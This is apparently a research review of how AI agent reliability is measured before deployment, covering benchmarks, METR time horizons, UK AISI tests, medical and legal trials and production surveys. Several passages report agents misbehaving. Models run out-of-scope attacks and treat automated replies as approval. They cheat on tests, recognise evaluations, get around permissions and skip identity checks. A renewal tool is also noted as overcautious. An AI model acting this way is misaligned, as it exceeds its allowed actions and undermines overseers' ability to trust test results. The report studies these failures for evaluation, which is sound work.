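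Agents were worse on tau-bench than on GAIA, however, at telling which of their answers were right. All of them were badly overconfident on tau-bench, and most agents' confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had some ability to tell which answers to trust, but this ability had hardly improved over time and had worsened in some recent models.

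The tests suggest that a retailer starting with structured customer service can't rely on its assistant to recognise difficult cases and pass them to staff. A rule that refers cases by refund size or type of request would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the assistant's assessment of its own work.

The difference between the two benchmarks supports starting with structured tasks, since reliability there has at least been improving. It also counts against using success on those tasks to decide when a model is ready for open-ended ones. A developer that tracked only the airline scores would have seen steady progress and might have expected the same from a general assistant.

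### Rule violations and wrong refunds

Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all the models. Issuing refunds, stage 3 of the retailer's plan, looks like a well-defined task, but clear rules evidently don't guarantee that an agent will calculate the amount correctly. The retailer could use ordinary software to calculate the amount from the order record and leave the assistant to decide only whether a refund is due.

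The group examined the whole record of each task as well as its result. In one example, an airline agent correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so the agent would pass a test of outcomes, but an impostor who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut.

Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but this result depends on how the group converted scores into severity levels. GPT-4o graded each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. When calculating the harm score, however, the group counted errors graded up to 8 as medium. A developer less tolerant of privacy breaches could set a lower cutoff and count more of the same errors as high severity.

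Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated pilot to live use, with stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. They don't propose numerical thresholds. They warn that developers can improve the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that good scores are necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

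### Objections to the study

The group tested agents on two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and used only one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and feeds back the results. A scaffold that made the agent check its work before finishing might have produced quite different scores. The group acknowledges both limitations and plans to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. It also acknowledges that a language model is an imperfect judge of violations and wants to develop measures that humans have validated.

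The group argues that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because high capability ensures reliability only in a model that never makes mistakes. Below perfect accuracy, two models can succeed equally often and differ greatly in how easy they are to use safely, as agents A and B do. The study's comparisons support this argument, since smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

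An agent can also be too consistent. A brainstorming tool that always produced the same ten ideas would be useless. The group responds that developers can reweight the dimensions or drop those that don't suit the task. This is reasonable, but it could let a developer drop whichever dimension its product fails, so developers should set the dimensions and weights before testing.

The group also argues that its measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind the failures of Replit's agent, Operator and New York's chatbot before release. It did not test those systems, however, and the right test is easier to identify after a failure. OpenAI had already measured Operator's weakness and knew at launch that the agent sometimes failed to ask for confirmation. Finding a weakness through testing helps only if someone has decided beforehand how much weakness is acceptable.

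The study's results may also be out of date, since it includes no model released after May 2026. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test in which two newer models had to break into a simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Newer models can therefore be consistent even on a long task whose steps nobody has specified.

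That is some evidence against a general plateau in reliability, but it comes from a single task with an exact goal. Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 22%. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and no human defenders were trying to stop them. Properly challenging the Princeton result would require running the newer models on many tasks of different kinds.

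### Shorter tasks for higher reliability

METR measures how long a task can be before an agent becomes too unreliable. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long experts take on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

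The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an invented agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long. The same curve then gives the other values in this table.

| Required chance of success | Longest task, in expert time |
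|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes |
| 99% | About 70 seconds |

An agent reported to have a four-hour horizon might therefore meet a 99% standard only on tasks that take a person about a minute. The last row is an extrapolation, however, and real failures on very short tasks may not follow the curve.

METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. If the invented agent's successors improved at that rate and the shape of the curve stayed the same, they would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time in about seven months, and 99% of the time in a little under two years. A developer that can't yet justify a stage may only have to wait, though nobody knows whether reliability at the 99% level improves as fast as the 50% horizon.

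Estimates of a model's 50% horizon can change even when the model does not. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If a firm's gate required a particular horizon, either revision could have changed whether an agent passed.

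METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", which suggests that the model had exceeded the range the tasks can measure. As agents complete more of the tasks, fewer failures remain to fit the curve, and METR says its results become more sensitive to the choice of analysis. The tasks are also mainly about software and research, so the retailer can't use an agent's horizon on them to determine how long a billing dispute the agent can handle.

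### Re-testing after a model upgrade

A new model can be better on average but worse in an important respect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI's September simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulations ran with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off.

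OpenAI, however, found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Coding for OpenAI's employees and attacking a simulated network present different opportunities to misbehave, so a customer might find Astra an improvement for ordinary programming but would have reason to tighten its permissions for security testing.

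In AISI's tests, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A firm upgrading from one of the older models would therefore need to add tests of how Astra interprets vague answers to its requests.

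Upgrading to a more accurate model can expose customers to new errors. Suppose the retailer's old model handles 90 out of 100 kinds of request correctly and staff have learned to take the other ten. A new model handles 95 correctly, but four of the five kinds it gets wrong are ones the old model got right. If the retailer upgrades without changing which requests go to staff, customers will start receiving wrong answers to those four kinds.

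To find those four, the retailer has to run both models on the same cases and compare the results one by one. Pan and colleagues advise developers to re-test whatever a change to the system affects. A small change to one tool might require re-testing only the tasks that use that tool. A new model affects every task, so the retailer should return to an earlier stage, in which staff approve the assistant's actions, until it has repeated the tests.

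Repeating old tests isn't enough to catch failures that no previous model has shown. AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable, but calls detecting these new failures "an urgent and open technical question". The retailer can at least watch a new model more closely when it has an ability the old one lacked.

### What controlled tests leave out

Tau-bench's simulated customers are language models, each given a written persona and goal. They can be vague or informal, but they don't necessarily lie, lose their temper or discover that a certain phrase gets them a refund. A language model also wrote the Princeton group's paraphrases. These tests don't include the employee who would review the agent's work, so they can't measure how often that employee would catch its mistakes.

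Most tests also keep the agent's environment fixed, but in use, a retailer may change its returns policy, its supplier may rename a field in a database and its courier may update a tracking page. Rabanser and colleagues recommend varying such details automatically in tests and repeating the tests at intervals, because an agent can get worse without any change to the model. AISI has found that allowing agents more computing power changes what they can do, so a developer that allows its agent more in use than in testing hasn't fully tested the system it deploys.

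Agents can also pass a test by breaking its rules. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it examined had tried to cheat on at least some of its cyber-security tests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of them. AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal as cheating. It says its staff read the transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published results, and that to its knowledge no model has cheated undetected. A company that looks only at final scores would lack this safeguard.

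A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and this is the hardest problem to correct for. AISI called it the main limitation of its results on Astra, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its own evaluations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed none. But it found that two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell a test from real use when asked to.

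A model that recognizes it is being tested might follow the rules more carefully because it expects to be graded, or break them more freely because it believes nothing in the simulation is real. The size of this effect is unknown, so evaluators cannot simply adjust the score. A retailer can reduce the problem by testing its assistant on real messages from the previous month, which should contain fewer signs of a test than messages written for the purpose.

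## Trials and audits in medicine and law

The tests described so far mostly leave out the person who checks the model's work. Medicine is a good field in which to study that person, because clinics already run randomised trials and record what happens to patients afterwards. Across the five medical uses below, the model's output reaches the patient more and more directly.

| Use | Who took part | Compared with | Who could stop an error |
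|---|---|---|---|
| Note-writing tools | 238 physicians, randomised | Usual note-writing | The physician who signs the note |
| Decision support in Kenya | 9,691 patients, randomised by clinician | The same records system without the model | The clinician who chooses the treatment |
| Interviews before a clinic visit | 100 patients | No control group | A physician watching live, then the patient's clinician |
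| Prescription renewals in Utah, first phase | Patients renewing one of about 190 drugs | No control group | A physician who approves each renewal |
| Health advice to the public | 1,298 people given invented symptoms, randomised | Whatever they would use at home | The user |

American regulation of medical software also depends partly on who checks the output. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly isn't exempt under this provision. The law therefore separates two stages of deployment, but the exemption doesn't depend on how often professionals catch errors.

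### Notes that a physician signs

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The physician who signs the note is one of the best people to check it, because she can compare the draft with her memory of the consultation.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, or their usual methods for two months. Nabla cut the time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the saving from DAX was too small to distinguish from chance. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, reports that both tools improved physicians' well-being scores.

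Studies with weaker designs had suggested much larger time savings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated consultations, a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1%. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, which compared real visits without randomising them, found a 28% reduction. The figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tools and measures, and physicians in the randomised trial used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. Still, a hospital that planned its staffing around the simulation would probably have saved less time than it expected.

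Physicians in the randomised trial said the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes, often omissions, and reported one mild safety event. These reports cover only the mistakes physicians noticed, so they can't show what share of all mistakes was caught. Omissions may be especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. For example, if a draft leaves out an allergy, the physician has to remember that the patient mentioned it.

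Rare oversights matter at the current scale of use. *Beyond human ears* cites a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used AI scribes in 2.5 million consultations over 14 months. If one note in 10,000 contained a serious error that the physician missed, those errors would have affected 250 patients.

### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced its decision-support tool in stages. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes an early system of fixed reminders for common conditions, followed by a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician asked. Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases before developing the tool further. The next version, AI Consult 2.0, checked the clinician's notes automatically. Even if it finds no failures, an audit of 100 cases can't rule out a failure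 rate of up to about 3%, but clinicians still made every decision.

Across 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who had AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether patients did better as a result, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

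The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but the trial's adjusted estimate favours the tool. The split of patients between the two groups varied widely by clinic. At one clinic, the AI group treated 329 patients and the control group 24, so the raw totals mix the effect of the tool with differences between clinics. After adjustment, the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit is possible.

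Both Penda studies could be right. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. A developer who measured only the quality of the records would have overestimated the short-term benefit to patients.

In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had issued a red alert, which flags something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

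The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Since it had rated only 82 pieces of advice as neutral or worse, at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that was mostly or entirely sound. A human reviewer can therefore fail by disregarding good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The AI group's main analysis included 4,693 patients, which suggests that the tool causes serious harm to fewer than about 1 in 1,600 patients, assuming the reviewers were right about every case. Agweyu and colleagues say that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare outcomes such as death.

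### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

Researchers can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. They sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

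A catch rate of one-third leaves two-thirds of the expected loss in place. The task closely resembles the first stage of the retailer's plan, so the retailer shouldn't assume this stage is safe just because someone approves each message.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the group that received correct advice. All the physicians had completed training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice.

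Both experiments were small and involved no real patients. Physicians might be more careful when a mistake could hurt someone, or less careful when they have many more messages to answer.

In an "assistive" use, a person sees the model's output before it takes effect, but she can catch an error only if she reads the output, has the information to recognise the mistake and has time to look for it. A fluent draft may also steer her towards the model's conclusion before she has reached her own. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 22% of the drafts contained an error. Reviewers may catch an even smaller share of errors where errors are rarer, because people have less reason to watch a model that usually succeeds.

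### Patient interviews under live supervision

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's language-model system for medical conversations, with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Up to five days before the visit, AMIE talked to patients directly, asking about their symptoms and suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient asked or if there was potential clinical harm, severe distress or a danger to anyone.

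The researchers started with ten patients, then paused recruitment to check that the supervision worked. Ten safe conversations would support only the claim that fewer than about 26% of conversations are dangerous, so the pause was mainly useful for testing the safeguards. The researchers made no changes and continued.

The supervisors never stopped a conversation. They spoke up three times, twice to clarify symptoms or when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as a future one. Zero stops in 100 conversations suggests a stop rate below about 3%. This estimate treats AMIE as a single system, but the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one after 50 conversations. Taken separately, 50 conversations without a stop would only support a rate below about 6% for each version.

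AMIE's diagnostic accuracy depends heavily on how clinicians use it. Its list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, which helps a clinician decide what to examine. But its first choice was right in only 56% of cases, so a system that treated patients based on it would often have treated the wrong condition. The comparison puts AMIE at some disadvantage, because it had no physical examination or new test results.

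The clinicians who saw the patients were supposed to read AMIE's summary or the transcript as a second check. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they had not had a chance to read either. They returned no surveys for the other visits, so the true proportion could be higher.

The study's eligibility rules were also hard to enforce. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, but in two conversations the patient wanted help with something in those categories rather than the problem recorded for the appointment. Developers who limit a model to a narrow set of inputs can likewise receive inputs outside that set.

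Live supervision takes a physician about as long as holding the conversation herself, so a clinic could hardly use it routinely. The next stage would need evidence about a weaker check, such as a nurse monitoring several conversations at once. The AMIE study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have without the system.

### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

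In January 2026 Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI software renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to do this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The state's agreement with Doctronic therefore defines the stages of deployment.

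The software can only renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or prescribe controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of physician review. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. In the third, physicians review a random sample.

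According to Fortune (2026), physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the software can process that category independently. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the rule differently, as a review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively.

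A run of 250 renewals without an error supports a failure rate below about 1.2%, or 1 in 84, by the zero-failure bound. Another 1,000 renewals without an error would lower the limit to about 0.24%, or 1 in 420. A 1.2% failure rate would mean about 120 mistakes in every 10,000 renewals. Many might be harmless, such as renewing a skin cream that the patient no longer needs, but some could be dangerous.

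Later sampling would find some errors that the first review missed. Fortune reports that physicians will check 10% of renewals after the threshold. If 1,000 renewals included ten wrong ones, a 10% sample would on average contain one of them, and that patient might already have taken the medicine. Sampling helps reviewers notice a rise in the failure rate, but it does little to protect patients whose renewals nobody reviews.

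Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second reviewed the case. At least one of them supported renewal in 97% of cases.

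The 97% figure is biased in the software's favour, because second opinions on disagreements can only raise the rate of agreement. For a fair estimate, a second physician would also have to review some of the renewals that the first approved. If every initial disagreement counted as a failure, 250 cases at the observed rate would show only that the failure rate was below about 12%. Counting them all would be too harsh, because in most of these cases the second physician thought the request for more information unnecessary. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about how the software's judgement compares with a physician's, but it doesn't show that the judgement is correct, since two physicians can agree and both be wrong.

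The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they might have had no way of knowing if it had failed to ask about a symptom. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and the state later listed stronger records requirements among its improvements to the pilot. The state has also begun an independent evaluation.

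Physicians considered 31% of the software's decisions not to renew a prescription overly cautious. It is better to err toward caution, though a delay can harm a patient who has run out of medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. A less cautious version would need new evidence, because the earlier reviews tested a system that passed more cases to physicians.

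Before the pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Matching treatment plans is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so the fall to 91% doesn't show that the software got worse.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The board said it had learned of the project only after launch. The state refused, saying that a physician still reviewed every decision. This is a reasonable defence of the first phase if the physicians catch most errors, but it doesn't apply to the later phases. The American College of Physicians objected that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition, and it opposed letting AI approve renewals without a physician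 reviewing them at the time.

The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase, so the results describe assistive use, not the autonomous use the pilot is meant to test.

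Utah has widened the programme to other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October there were pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic, and that two large health systems had signed on. Legion renews psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce again required physicians to review the first 250 requests. The software must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Using the same number for different medicines is simple to administer, but physicians should review more requests when errors are more dangerous.

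### Health advice without a professional

Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to catch its mistakes themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

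When given the whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. These participants chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

Conversation transcripts show that the right answer was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out important details; 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with incomplete information. Second, participants often failed to include the right condition in their final answers even when the model had mentioned it. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking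 the right ones.

The models also made mistakes that a layperson would struggle to spot. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The models advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Nobody came to harm, because the symptoms were invented. People in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully than someone working from a script, or they might be too anxious to. Newer models may also ask better questions. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an open-ended health service by the model's medical knowledge alone. Scores on medical exam questions were almost uncorrelated with how well participants did, and results from tests with simulated patients were only weakly correlated. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, discussing this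 study and related research, advised patients not to use public models for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care.

### Legal research and invented citations

Lawyers use language models to find earlier court decisions that support an argument. A reader can verify most citations in a minute or two by looking up the case, so legal research should be one of the easier assistive uses to check.

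The best-known audit is *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, first released in 2024. They put just over 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a legal database before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement about the law or claimed that a source supported something it didn't. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database.

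A language model that searches a database of cases is less likely to invent one, but it can still misdescribe a real case. Misdescriptions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to read the decision, not just confirm that it exists. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, even if the model makes fewer of them.

Newer results are better, though no audit has repeated the Stanford test on the same products. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal tools with lawyers working without AI on about 200 research questions. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results don't show whether their tools have improved. A product that outscores the average lawyer can still make too many errors for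 anyone to file its work without checking it.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed realistic assignments. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview produced stronger analysis but more invented material. Students using Vincent AI, which draws on a legal database, submitted work with about as few hallucinations as students without AI. The trial measured the work students were ready to hand in, so it included any errors they had failed to catch.

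Courts have penalized lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases invented by AI tools. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York submitted a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them $5,000. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer in California prepared an outline with AI tools, including legal research products, and a second firm used it in a brief without checking the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Looking up all 27 at two minutes each would have taken less than an hour. The firms had to pay about $31,000 towards the other side's costs.

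The retired judge overseeing the dispute in *Lacey* wrote that the invented authorities had initially persuaded, or at least intrigued, him. He discovered they were fake only when he looked them up. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in one brief were fabricated and fined the lawyer $10,000. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either. A second or third professional reader can miss an error if each assumes someone else has checked.

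Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a database of court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, had recorded more than 500 worldwide by November 2025. The count shows that the threat of sanctions has not made everyone check their citations, though it can't be converted into a failure rate. A firm could check more reliably by using ordinary software to confirm that every cited case exists, leaving lawyers to judge whether the cases support the argument.

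### What trials add, and why they come late

Trials can measure how well a model and its users perform together, which a benchmark of the model alone can't. The combination can do worse than the model alone, even when the users are competent. The Oxford participants did far worse than the models they were using. Bean and colleagues also cite earlier research in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

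A control group also shows what would have happened anyway. Without one, Penda could have credited AI Consult for the 98% of patients who had no treatment failure, even though patients whose clinicians lacked the tool did just as well.

Trials and audits take time. Researchers need ethical approval, participants and follow-up, and journals then review the results. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and submitted their paper that December, but the journal accepted it only in June 2026. The trial used GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, before they submitted the paper. The Oxford study, published in 2026, tested models from 2024. Its low scores are therefore a poor estimate of how well people would do with a current model, and the same is true of the Stanford audit's error rates.

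Findings about reviewers may stay valid longer than findings about models, since physicians will still have crowded inboxes after the next model is released. But the share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on the kinds of error a model makes, so a hospital can't rely on an old figure alone. It can measure its own rate by occasionally planting a known error in a reviewer's queue, with a safeguard that stops the draft from reaching a patient. This takes weeks rather than years, and the hospital can repeat it whenever the model changes.

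## Usage data and surveys of working deployments

Companies that can't wait years for a trial can look at what others already do with agents. Surveys and usage logs cover more people and newer models than the trials in medicine and law. But they mostly record how much freedom people give an agent and contain little data on how often its work was wrong.

### Short runs and human checks

*Measuring Agents in Production*, first published in December 2025, draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main survey results cover only the 86 systems in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so some of its best-known figures are based on few answers.

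| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| A language model checks outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Core technical performance is the main difficulty | 38% | 29 survey answers |
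| The team sets the order of the work in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The team evaluates without a benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

Short runs limit how many errors can build up before someone can correct them. At the 99% success rate per step used earlier, an agent would complete about 90% of ten-step runs without an error, compared with 37% of 100-step runs.

Prototypes and research systems ran for more steps than deployed systems before anyone intervened. Teams may cut back an agent's autonomy as launch approaches, or the most autonomous prototypes may never launch. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

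Most teams chose tasks where an agent could save people time. Of those with deployed agents, 80% wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. One agent prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval, and another helps engineers find the cause of a system failure. About two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, which is still faster than a busy employee and leaves time for checks. Just over half served the company's own staff.

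The paper calls reliability the top difficulty, but the survey evidence for this is thin. Eleven of 29 respondents put "core technical performance" first, a category that combines reliability with scalability, speed and limits on computing resources. In five of the 20 interview cases, errors increased as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. This is fairly direct support for starting with simpler tasks, although it is based on what teams told interviewers, not on published failure rates.

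### Reliability from the system around the model

The interviewed teams made imperfect models usable mainly by limiting what the models could do. One team's AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each check but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent updates code for newer versions of Spark, a data-processing program, and works only in a sandbox, where automated tests check the results.

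Teams also limited permissions. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three kept theirs in a sandbox or simulation away from live systems. One team built a layer of software between the agent and its production tools, so the agent could use only the functions the layer offered. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

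Read-only access limits the damage a model can do however badly it performs, but a good record under such limits is weak evidence for removing them. If the insurance agent works well for a year, the company learns how well the model performs three checks in a fixed order, but almost nothing about whether it could choose the checks itself.

Many teams would also struggle to say how often their agents fail. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Programmers can check an agent's code by running it, but the insurance team learns of some mistakes only when they cause financial losses or delay a patient's approval.

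A few teams had a second language model rate its confidence in each answer. They sent the low-confidence answers to experts, who also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is more informative for deciding whether to move to more open-ended tasks, because it can reveal mistakes that the second model missed.

### Who took part, and when

The researchers recruited through their professional networks, a Berkeley conference on agents, an online course and a meetup. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and all needed their employers' permission to talk. Because the researchers wanted to describe successful deployments, they left out companies that abandoned an agent after an expensive failure. Some of those companies may also have used short runs and human checks. Without data on them, the study can show that constraints are common among agents that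 reach users, but not that constraints are why those agents reached users.

Even if the 31 answers about evaluation were a random sample, the true share relying on people could be from about 57% to 86%. The researchers present their results as qualitative evidence, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Data collection ended in November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Later agents can work for longer, so the ten-step figure may already be out of date. The distinction between agents that people check and agents that act alone is likely to stay relevant longer than any particular step count.

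### Longer turns and automatic approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs instead of interviews. It examines Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers built on its API.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users, who doubled the user base by mid-February, may have brought shorter tasks, and that others had returned to work from holiday hobby projects. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth in long turns reflects a small group of ambitious users rather than typical use.

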